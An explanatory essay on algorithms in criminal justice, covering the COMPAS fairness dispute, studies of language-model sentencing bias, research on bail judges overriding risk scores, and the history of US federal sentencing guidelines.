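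The article opens with Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old shoplifter with armed robbery convictions. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for another theft. These two cases prove little, because some people with a score of 8 will stay out of trouble. A judge with Borden's file could reasonably wonder why a teenager with four juvenile misdemeanours scored higher than an armed robber, but she could not have learned from that file that COMPAS made different mistakes for black and white people.

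Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. In *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016), William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan argued on its behalf that a score is fair if it indicates the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and that COMPAS scores met this test. ProPublica's own figures, in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, largely support them. 63 per cent of black defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, compared with 59 per cent of white defendants. A judge would therefore have no reason to discount such a score because the defendant was black.

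Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had kept some reoffenders who should have been outside the two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting this lowers the share of flagged people who reoffended, so the 61 per cent figure probably made COMPAS look more accurate than it was. But the correction barely changes the error rates in the table, so the finding about race still holds.

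### Why both sides had a point

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that the two standards of fairness conflict. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score can't generally be equally reliable for both and also make both kinds of error equally often. Her result follows from a formula:

false alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

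Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The false alarm rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags. If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false alarm rates must differ, except in cases of no practical use, such as a score that never raises a false alarm.

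Suppose a score is used on 1,000 people from a group where half reoffend and 1,000 from a group where 30 per cent do. In each group, 60 per cent of those it flags reoffend, and it misses 40 per cent of reoffenders.

| | Half reoffend | 30% reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| False alarms | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
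| False alarm rate | 40% | 17% |

The third row follows from the second, because 300 is 60 per cent of 500 and 180 is 60 per cent of 300. A law-abiding person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second, although a flag means the same in both groups. The pattern in Broward County was similar. In the journalists' data, about 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Putting those rates into the formula, with the other figures above, gives false alarm rates of about 44 and 23 per cent, close to what the journalists found.

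Designers could equalize the false alarm rates by requiring a higher score to flag someone from the first group. But then two people with the same score would be treated differently because of their race, which American courts probably wouldn't accept. The formula doesn't determine which standard matters more. A judge deciding how far to believe a score needs Northpointe's standard, but a man who gets a longer sentence because of a false alarm has good reason to care about ProPublica's.

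So unequal error rates alone don't show that the data reflect past discrimination, since they would appear even if the records were perfect. Equal reliability doesn't rule discrimination out either. COMPAS's developers and critics both tested it against arrests and charges, which leave out crimes that the police missed. Suppose that 40 people in every 100 commit a new crime in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police arrest 30 of those 40 in one and 20 in the other. A score fitted to arrests will rate people in the first neighbourhood as 50% riskier, although they behave no worse. It will also pass a reliability test that uses the same arrest records. No judge could detect this from one file, and a researcher with thousands of files would need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on the police.

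### Tests of language models

Researchers can test a language model by changing one irrelevant fact in a case and asking it for a sentence again, which would be impractical with a court. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They varied 65 features that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's wealth, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. They removed cases in which a feature was legally relevant, as a defendant's job is in a bribery case. They gave the resulting 177,100 versions of the facts to 16 models.

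In the main test, the researchers set 15 of the models to the least random setting. On average, changing an irrelevant fact changed the output in more than 15 per cent of the judgments. Some of these changes may have been random, because a model can give different answers to identical text even on that setting. To separate bias from chance, the researchers looked for effects that consistently went in the same direction. Testing 96 possible effects, with a 10 per cent chance of a false positive for each, would make about ten look significant by chance alone. Fourteen of the 15 models showed significantly more such effects than chance would explain.

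The biases often resembled those that earlier researchers had found in courts. When sex made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences, and people registered as rural residents tended to get longer ones. Hu and colleagues also found that the models whose sentences came closest to the real ones were more biased, as one would expect if they had learned the courts' biases along with their usual sentences. Sexual orientation also affected the sentences some models gave, though Chinese judgments rarely mention it, so that bias must come from other text in the training data.

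The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average, and the average error was 219 per cent of the actual sentence. Since a sentence can't be more than 100 per cent too short, some of the models' sentences must have been more than three times as long as the real ones. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and lacked the step-by-step reasoning of more advanced ones, and the researchers did not try elaborate instructions. Still, the larger and newer models in the sample were no less biased.

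Other tests have found better results, particularly for consistency. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), an Israeli pilot study, found that the models' sentences correlated strongly with those of real courts and were similar in severity. The sentences also varied little between runs or between models. These findings are hard to reconcile with an average error of more than five years, but the two studies used different cases and models.

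*LLMs AS SIMULATED JURORS*, by Sun, Zappala and colleagues, used three models to repeat an experiment on mock juries in sexual assault cases. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models varied less than human jurors and convicted less readily, but had the same psychological biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models and found them less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one good quality colours the judgement of everything else, but more prone to see a person as morally better because somebody had wronged them. Their answers also varied noticeably between runs.

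Models that are consistent from run to run can still be sensitive to wording. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question about a legal text could lead a model to a very different conclusion. AI judges can also be "very persuadable", according to a study covered in The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026). In a courtroom, both sides would look for the wording that worked. Most of the models named in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but that would need testing.

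### Consistent and wrong

Another Israeli study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), makes the strongest claim for the models. It gave two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

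The first result is useful evidence about noise, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion about accuracy. That conclusion uses the judges' average as a stand-in for the correct sentence, which is unknown by the study's own account. The study's argument is that a model closer to the average is closer to any plausible correct sentence, but this doesn't follow. Suppose that the judges average eight years with a standard deviation of three, and a model always gives ten. The model is two years from the average and a typical judge is about 2.4 years from it, so the model does better on the study's measure. It is also more accurate if the correct sentence is eight years, but if the correct sentence is five, the model is five years too harsh every time, with a mean squared error of 25, against 18 for the judges.

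Running the model again would not reveal the problem, because it would give the same ten-year sentence. Using a different model might not help either, since companies train their models on much of the same text. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* compared three models' decisions with human ones in 150 cases and found agreement in only 56 to 68 per cent. The models consistently favoured rehabilitation. They may have been too lenient, or the people too strict, and the models' consistency does not show which.

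Agreement among models can also hide disagreement among people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that courts often apply. The models' answers varied much less than the people's, even where the two groups' typical answers were similar. A judge who saw five models agree on a sentence might think the case was easy, even if five of her colleagues would each have chosen a different term.

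Once people find a consistent error, they can correct it everywhere at once. In 1993 the US Sentencing Commission stopped counting the weight of the carrier, such as blotter paper, in LSD cases and assigned each dose a fixed 0.4 milligrams. It also let people already in prison ask for shorter terms. But the Commission could change only its own guidelines. Congress did not change the statute that set mandatory minimum sentences, and in 1996 the Supreme Court confirmed that the carrier's weight still counted under that statute.

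## When judges override an algorithm, do they improve on it?

A judge who overrides an algorithm is trusting her own assessment of the case over the algorithm's. When they differ about what a person will do next, such as whether he will commit another crime, researchers can often check which prediction was right. They have compared experts with formulas in this way for about a century, and in most studies the experts were no more accurate than the formulas.

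### Meehl and the broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas make better predictions about people. For a fair comparison, both had to use the same facts and predict one of a few outcomes, such as a prisoner keeping or breaking his parole. The expert could combine the facts however she liked, while the formula used a fixed rule based on what had happened to similar people in the past.

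*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts the earliest study Meehl found, which was about parole in Illinois. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess picked 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, offence and whether he had ever held a job, and gave him a point for each one in his favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

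Burgess also compared predictions based on his points with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man was safe to parole were right 86 per cent of the time using the points, compared with 85 and 80 per cent for the psychiatrists. Predictions that a man was likely to break parole were right 51 per cent of the time using the points, compared with 30 and 51 per cent for the psychiatrists. Most of the margins are small, but the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" in hard cases, while Burgess had to use the points to make a prediction for every man.

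Later reviews found much the same in other fields. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues collected 136 comparisons between formulas and experts. The formula was more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46 per cent of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48 per cent, and the expert was clearly better in under 6 per cent. People who cite the review to show that formulas beat experts tend to leave out the near-ties. Even in those cases, though, the formula has the advantage of costing less than the expert.

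Meehl accepted that an expert is sometimes right to overrule a formula. Suppose a professor goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten, so a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go this Friday. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

The broken leg justifies an override because the formula leaves it out, anyone can check it, and it is strong enough to reverse the prediction. A new fact can be relevant but too weak to justify an override. If the professor only had a cold, for example, his chance of going might fall from 90 to 70 per cent, and "he will go" would still be the better guess.

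People who look for exceptions like the broken leg tend to find too many. Suppose a friend of the professor makes a prediction for each of 100 Fridays. If she always follows the formula, she is right 90 times. If she overrides it only on the two Fridays when he can't walk, she is right 92 times. But if she also overrides it on ten other Fridays, because it is raining or he sounded tired, and he goes as usual on nine of them, she is right only 84 times. That is worse than always following the formula, even though she caught both Fridays when he couldn't walk.

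A judge is in a similar position. Every defendant has something unusual about him, so she can nearly always find a detail that the formula leaves out and a plausible story about why it matters. Her feedback is also lopsided, because nobody finds out if she jails a man who would have behaved well, but the newspapers may report it if she releases a man who then attacks someone. Meehl's answer was for other people to count how often an expert's exceptions turn out to be right, however she arrives at them.

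### Why the formula usually wins

Recht argues that a good formula does better than experts in this kind of comparison almost by definition. Suppose 100 prisoners are identical in every fact the formula uses, and 30 will reoffend. If the aim is to be right as often as possible, the best prediction is that none will, which is right 70 times. An expert might reasonably feel she should pick out 30 reoffenders. If her instinct is no better than chance, she will correctly pick about nine, wrongly pick 21 others, and be right about 58 times overall. To beat 70, she needs information the formula lacks, and more than half of the people she picks must reoffend.

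The best prediction depends on how errors are scored. A formula that predicts no reoffending in this group misses all 30 reoffenders, and a court that cared more about missing them than about false alarms would want a different prediction. But it could write that preference into the formula too. Recht argues that people who agree to judge predictions by their average score have more or less chosen the statistical rule already. He also warns that relying on such tools can erode expertise and replace human judgement in decisions that call for discretion.

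A judge who says she has seen a hundred young men like this one is relying on an average, as an algorithm does, but with a smaller sample and no written record. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to using averages to predict what an individual will do. If 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. If we knew all the causes at work in his life, we could say for certain whether he would. That may be true, but no judge knows all the causes. The medical statistician Bradford Hill answered the same objection in medicine by pointing out that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is no use either.

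### Bail judges who could see the algorithm's advice

In Meehl's comparisons, the expert and the formula worked separately. In court, the judge usually sees the recommendation before deciding whether to follow it, and one could reasonably hope that the two together do better than either alone. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, found that an algorithm could substantially outperform judges working alone. It did not settle whether judges could improve on an algorithm's advice by choosing when to reject it.

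Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges improve on an algorithm by overriding it, using bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm was a simple points system based on factors such as age and past arrests. It scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 for risk of a new arrest, about 16 per cent of cases.

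The judges also saw facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warnings from the officer who prepared the report. They could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18 per cent of cases. They jailed 12 per cent of the people the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended jailing.

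The researchers faced two problems in testing whether the overrides helped. The first was that some judges are more lenient than the algorithm's designers, which is a difference in values, not a mistake. So they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared how many of those people missed court or were arrested again with how many would have done so if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

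The harder problem is that nobody knows what a jailed person would have done if released. Judges overrode the algorithm to jail some of the people with the lowest scores, so those people's outcomes are missing. Leaving them out could be badly misleading, because if judges are good at spotting dangerous people with low scores, the low scorers they released will be safer than low scorers in general, and the algorithm will look better than it is.

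The court's rota for judges offered a solution. Among people arrested at the same time and place, it was more or less chance which judge each of them got, so every judge saw roughly the same mix of defendants. Suppose one judge jails 15 per cent of her low scorers and another releases practically all of his. The behaviour of his low scorers is then a good estimate of how hers would have behaved if she had released them all. For groups where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted the judges' release rates against misconduct rates, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent.

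Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. About 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The researchers calculated that automatic decisions would have prevented about 300 offences and missed court dates a year without jailing more people.

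The judges chose whom to jail so poorly that releasing everyone would apparently have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9 per cent to 14.7 per cent. The total number of cases would still have risen, because the judges released only 83 per cent of defendants. There were about 13 cases of misconduct for every 100 people arrested, and there would have been nearly 15 if everyone had been released. On these figures, the city jailed 17 people in every 100 to prevent one or two cases.

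Some of these estimates are rough. The 69 per cent figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to over 95 per cent. The main result is more robust, because the researchers got similar answers when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society. A judge's focus on preventing violence therefore wouldn't explain the result. When the researchers replaced the city's points system with a machine-learning model like the one Kleinberg and colleagues had built, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95 per cent.

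### What set the better judges apart

The other 10 per cent of judges, about six people, made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. The true share could be close to zero or above 20 per cent. But the differences between judges weren't just luck, because those who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half.

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The worse group contained the judges they could say, with at least 90 per cent confidence, did worse than the algorithm. The better group contained all the others, so it was broader than the top 10 per cent. Compared with the algorithm, the better group's decisions still lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points, while the worse group's raised it by 3.5.

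It would be hard to pick out the better judges from their CVs. The only clear pattern was that former police officers were less likely to be among them. Experience, sex, race, politics, a law degree and a past job as a prosecutor made no detectable difference. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for people with similar scores and records.

The better and worse judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm left out. The worse judges were harder on people who had no telephone number or had an address in another state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose reports contained specific warnings, which did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, and less on race.

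The worse judges also overreacted after handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and the judge had usually not released that person. Yet over their next four shifts, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, mostly because they jailed people whom the algorithm rated as low risk. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Among all the judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

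Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set for release rather than from better predictions. They more often required supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems, while the worse judges more often demanded money. If supervision and treatment improve people's behaviour, fewer of the people released by a judge who orders them will commit misconduct, even if she is no better at telling who is dangerous. That would still be an advantage over the algorithm, which could not recommend treatment, but it wouldn't show that she had good instincts about people.

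### Recommendations and blame

Judges may follow an algorithm's advice for reasons unrelated to whether it is right, so even if most overrides make predictions worse, judges should not necessarily follow the advice more often. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. Bail judges there already received each defendant's predicted risk. From June 2011, they also received an explicit recommendation not to demand money bail from people with low or moderate scores. The predictions stayed the same, so if judges only wanted information, the recommendation should have made no difference.

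In fact it made a large one. Judges let low- and moderate-risk people go without money bail about 50 per cent more often, a rise of 10 to 15 percentage points compared with the trend for high-risk people, who got no such recommendation. A second method compared people just below the cut-off for high risk with people just above it, before and after the change, and also gave an effect of around 50 per cent. (In another version of the paper, Albright puts the effect near the cut-off at 30 to 40 per cent.)

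Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone on her own initiative and he attacks a stranger, she gets the blame. If the state recommended the release, she can share the blame with the legislature. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since nobody recorded what the judges were thinking. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it saved effort or told them what the legislature wanted.

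Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more black defendants were less likely to follow it. The rule was the same for everyone, but it widened a racial gap because judges could choose whether to apply it.

Something similar happens with sentencing guidelines. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl (2012) studied cases in which somebody had miscalculated the recommended sentence. When the error made the recommendation too high or too low, the actual sentences moved in the same direction. If judges follow even miscalculated recommendations, their agreement with a system is weak evidence that its sentence is right.

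McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of a judge who finds it costly to go against advice. Let c be the harm done by jailing someone who would have behaved, and d the harm done by releasing someone who does not. If p is the chance that he will misbehave, releasing him has an expected cost of p × d and jailing him has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. A judge who wants to do the least harm should therefore release him whenever

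p ≤ c ÷ (c + d)

Now suppose that the algorithm recommends jail, and that the judge will suffer some extra blame, b, if she releases the man against this advice and it goes wrong. Her rule becomes

p ≤ c ÷ (c + d + b)

If c is 1 and d is 3, the judge should release anyone whose risk is 25 per cent or less. If b is 2, she will release only those whose risk is about 17 per cent or less. Suppose she has read a man's file, considered the algorithm's advice and put his risk at 20 per cent. By her own estimate she should release him, but she jails him to protect herself. If she instead expects trouble for jailing people whom the algorithm would release, she will release some people she thinks she should jail.

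In this model, the judge follows the algorithm's advice too often and fails to use information that only she has. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two partial remedies. If going against a recommendation to jail has especially bad consequences for the judge, the algorithm should make that recommendation less often. It could also make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that the judge has no default to follow and must use her own information.

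The model probably describes some courts better than others. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by about 14 percentage points where the advice switched from release to detention, so judges were paying attention to it. But they still rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, so they can't have been very reluctant to go against the advice.

### Deferring only when unsure

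The bail study suggests that most judges override too often, while the blame model describes judges who override too rarely. Both problems would be smaller if judges ignored the advice when they had good reason to be sure and followed it otherwise. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested advice designed for people who behave this way.

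In their online experiment, 1,083 people made hiring decisions about 25 imaginary applicants. They could see the job each applicant wanted but not his personality type, and the algorithm could see the type but not the job. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, so participants didn't need help with them. The algorithm's information was much more useful for sales jobs, where 60 per cent of applicants were good, and communications jobs, where 40 per cent were.

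One version of the algorithm gave the advice that would be right most often across all applicants. Another left out the engineers, on the assumption that people would get those right by themselves, and gave the best advice for the other two jobs. Two more versions gave no advice on personality types where the best advice was less clear-cut.

| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
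| Right most often across all applicants | 76.2% |
| The same, but silent on some types | 78.8% |
| Designed for the uncertain jobs only | 81.6% |
| Designed for the uncertain jobs, and silent on some types | 80.1% |
| Best algorithm with no human involved | 76.0% |

The algorithm that was best by itself was therefore not the best adviser. People who got its advice did about as well as if they had always followed it. People who got advice designed for the uncertain jobs beat both the algorithm and the people working alone, because they usually overrode it for the engineers and were right to do so.

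Results like this are in the minority. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 studies that compared people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with an algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16. Participants in the hiring game also had an unusual advantage, because a chart showed them exactly how many applicants of each kind were good and they could see when a decision was safe. A bail judge has no such chart. The worse judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm about as often as the better ones did, so they presumably felt just as sure of their reasons.

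### From bail to sentencing

All of these studies count something that happened, such as whether a released defendant turned up in court, or, in the hiring game, something the researchers had decided in advance. The bail judges also had only one legitimate aim, which was to release most people while keeping misconduct low. The law did not allow them to consider guilt or punishment, so a judge who jailed a low-risk man because his crime disgusted her was making a mistake by the law's standard.

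A sentencing judge can consider what the crime deserves, and nothing that happens later can show whether six years was a just sentence. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to sentencing, because judges may pursue several aims at once and the algorithms often cover only some of them. The finding about the 90 per cent therefore applies only to the predictive part of a sentence.

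Suppose a system recommends five years for a robber. A judge who wants to give him six because she is sure he will rob again is making a prediction, and the evidence from bail is a good reason to doubt it unless she knows an unusual fact that the system didn't consider. A judge who wants to give him four because he acted under threat is making a claim about blame, and a study of missed court dates can't show whether that claim is right.

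The two kinds of claim are harder to separate when the same fact affects both. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who saw risk scores when sentencing. Albright lists their work among studies in which people respond to the same score differently depending on the person's age or social class, and also cites their finding that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards black defendants with the same score. Leniency that depends on race is hard to defend on any theory of punishment, but leniency towards the young is easier to defend because youth lowers blame, even though it raises the score. A researcher who counted only new crimes might mark a short sentence for a 19-year-old as an error, even if he deserved it.

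## What happened when American judges were bound by a formula?

The bail judges could ignore the algorithm's advice. American federal judges had much less freedom in sentencing between 1987 and 2005, because the federal sentencing guidelines were binding. Those years are the longest real test of binding judges to a formula, and the years since show what judges do when they regain some of their freedom.

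### From the Sentencing Reform Act to Booker

Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984. Its main sponsors were Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, and Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican. Liberals mostly wanted equal treatment, and conservatives also wanted to stop judges being lenient. The Act abolished parole for new cases and created the US Sentencing Commission, the kind of permanent body Frankel had asked for. The Commission's guidelines applied to crimes committed after 1 November 1987. The top of a sentencing range could generally be no more than about 25 per cent above the bottom. A judge could leave the range if the case had some feature the Commission had not adequately considered, or if the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence because the defendant had helped catch or convict somebody else.

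Congress also passed mandatory minimum sentences, which are separate from the guidelines. These statutes set the lowest sentence a judge can give for a crime, usually based on one or two facts, such as the weight of a drug. If the minimum is higher than the guideline range, the judge has to follow the minimum.

The guidelines stopped being binding in 2005, when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker*. Freddie Booker was a crack cocaine dealer, and on the evidence his jury heard, the guidelines allowed a sentence of up to 262 months, or nearly 22 years. The judge then decided that Booker had probably dealt another 566 grams, which the jury had not considered, and the guidelines required at least 30 years. The Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial. It could have required juries to decide such facts, but instead it made the guidelines advisory, which gave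 judges more power over sentences than before.

Two decisions in 2007 loosened the rules further. In *Rita v. United States*, the Court allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence inside the range was reasonable. In *Gall v. United States*, it told them not to presume that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable.

### Judges under binding rules

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges' average sentences before and after the guidelines in 26 court offices that assigned cases at random. In 1986 and 1987, two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months. From 1988 to 1993, they differed by about 11 per cent, or 3.9 months. The gap fell by a third as a percentage but only a fifth in months, because sentences had become longer overall.

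The guidelines may not have caused all of the improvement. About half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 were not sentenced under them, because the crimes predated them or the courts were still hearing constitutional challenges. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the mandatory minimums for drug crimes that Congress enacted in 1986 contributed substantially. Parole authorities also had their own grid, which may have reduced differences in time served before 1987.

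A second study, *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999), found a similar change by another method. It estimated that the share of variation in sentences that came from the identity of the judge fell from 2.3 per cent in 1984–85 to 1.2 per cent in 1994–95. Both shares are small because most of the variation comes from differences between crimes, and any judge will give a murderer and a forger very different sentences. The choice of judge could still matter to the person being sentenced.

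Both studies measured differences in judges' average severity (level noise) but not their disagreements about particular cases (pattern noise). A narrow sentencing range limits those disagreements too, so the guidelines may have made judges more consistent than these figures suggest.

Many judges disliked the system anyway. In a 1996 survey, 73 per cent of federal trial judges thought mandatory guidelines were unnecessary. Stephen Trott, then a senior Justice Department official, urged the Commission in 1987 to leave judges little discretion. By 1994 he was a judge, and he wrote that "the cure is worse than the disease".

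### After the rules became advisory

Ryan Scott, a law professor at Indiana University, studied ten judges at the Boston courthouse in 2010. Four followed a pattern he called "free at last", the ABA Journal reported. They had rarely gone below the guideline range before *Booker* and did so much more often afterwards. Three others continued "business as usual". In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average gap between the sentences of the more lenient and the harsher judges grew to over two years.

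Ten judges in one courthouse are a weak basis for conclusions about the country. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013 working paper, published in the New York University Law Review in 2014) found that differences between judges had grown more in Boston than in the average court. Several of Scott's models also did not reach statistical significance.

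Yang matched sentencing records from across the country to the names of judges. To ensure that judges had comparable cases, she dropped every courthouse where defendants' age, sex, race, education or number of dependants varied suspiciously from judge to judge. This left about 270,000 cases from 163 courthouses. She then estimated how much longer a defendant's prison term would be under a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average. If judges' harshness follows a bell curve, about one judge in six is at least that harsh.

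| Period | Status of the guidelines | Extra months from a harsh judge | The same, without mandatory-minimum cases | Spread in how often judges chose to go below the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000 – Apr 2003 | Binding | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 – Jan 2005 | Binding, with stricter appeals | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 points |
| Jan 2005 – Nov 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 points |
| Dec 2007 – Sep 2009 | Advisory, with looser appeals | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 points |

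Yang found that the judge's effect on sentence length doubled, from 2.6 months to 5.3. But about half of that increase came before *Booker*, while the guidelines were still binding, so the ruling can't have caused that part. If mandatory-minimum cases are left out, the effect of a harsh judge barely changed after the ruling, from 3.2 months just before it to 3.3 at the end of the period. Part of the explanation for the early increase may be that the Supreme Court struck down similar rules in Washington State in June 2004, and some federal judges then stopped treating their own guidelines as binding before *Booker*.

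The last column is better evidence that the ruling mattered. It shows how much judges differed in going below the range without a prosecutor's request, and that difference more than doubled after *Booker*. So advisory guidelines probably made sentences depend more on the judge, but by less than the headline figure implies.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) later compared judges within 30 cities from 2005 to 2017. Ankney, in *If You're Unlucky or Black, Your Prison Sentence Could Be 63 Percent Longer*, cites this study as showing that some Philadelphia judges gave sentences 63 per cent longer than their colleagues did for identical crimes. But the study used real cases, so the crimes can't have been identical.

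In the year to September 2025, 51.5 per cent of sentences still fell inside the guideline range, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, up from 41.9 per cent in 2022 and close to the 2019 level. Another 31.2 per cent were variances, in which the judge went outside the range based on the general aims of sentencing law. Most of the rest fell below the range for reasons the guidelines recognised, such as a defendant's help to the prosecution. The yearly swings may partly reflect changes in which crimes the government prosecutes.

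Judges may sentence inside the range, as they do in half of cases, without agreeing with it. Mark Bennett, then a federal judge in Iowa, argued in 2014 that *Booker* had barely changed the length of most sentences because the guideline number acted as an anchor, according to a review by the Washington State Sentencing Guidelines Commission. Some judges may think the range is right. In a 2010 survey, 75 per cent of trial judges said the advisory system served the purposes of sentencing best, and only 3 per cent preferred the old mandatory one.

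### The prosecutor's share

The guidelines took discretion away from judges and made prosecutors' discretion more important. Suppose one prosecutor charges a dealer with a crime that carries a ten-year minimum, while another would have charged him with a lesser crime that leads to five. Before 1987, a judge who thought ten years excessive could usually have given him a similar sentence under either charge. Under binding rules she mostly couldn't, so the prosecutor's choice of charge largely determined the sentence.

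The police gained influence too. A drug sentence depended heavily on weight, and an undercover agent often decided how much to buy. An agent who asked for 60 grams instead of 40 could add years to the sentence without learning anything new about the dealer.

Judges could go below the sentencing range to reward a defendant for helping the authorities only if a prosecutor requested it. Anderson and colleagues report that in 1994, 8.5 per cent of defendants in Connecticut got such a reduction, compared with 49.3 per cent in eastern Pennsylvania. Differences in how much defendants helped are unlikely to explain all of this gap. The two prosecutors' offices also had different policies, and in Connecticut a committee had to approve every request. Studies that compare judges in the same courthouse would not detect this kind of disparity.

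Making the guidelines advisory did not return all of this power to judges, because mandatory minimums are statutes and *Booker* did not change them. Prosecutors may have used them more in response. In *Free at Last?*, Yang (2015) mentions prosecutors who said they were much less willing to forgo a mandatory minimum once judges could sentence far below the guidelines.

### Racial differences

Congress had told the courts to ignore race in sentencing, and the guidelines were partly meant to make sure they did. But the U.S. Sentencing Commission reported that in the fiscal years 2017 to 2021, black men still got sentences 13.4 per cent longer than comparable white men, and Hispanic men 11.2 per cent longer. Much of the difference came from decisions about who went to prison at all. Black men were 23.4 per cent less likely to get probation, and among people sent to prison the gaps were only 4.7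 per cent for black men and 1.9 per cent for Hispanic men. The Commission had reported a gap of 19.1 per cent for black men in 2012 to 2016, but it has since changed its method, so the gap may not have narrowed.

Researchers disagree about whether *Booker* widened the racial gap in sentencing. In 2010 the Commission put the gap between black and white men at about 5 per cent just before the ruling and 15 per cent after it. Yang found that the ruling added two months to the gap between black and white defendants, roughly doubling it, and that the increase was larger among judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never worked under binding rules. But Starr and Rehavi's *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) found no evidence of any increase. The Justice Roundtable, an advocacy coalition, claimed in *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018) that the gap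 had shrunk considerably.

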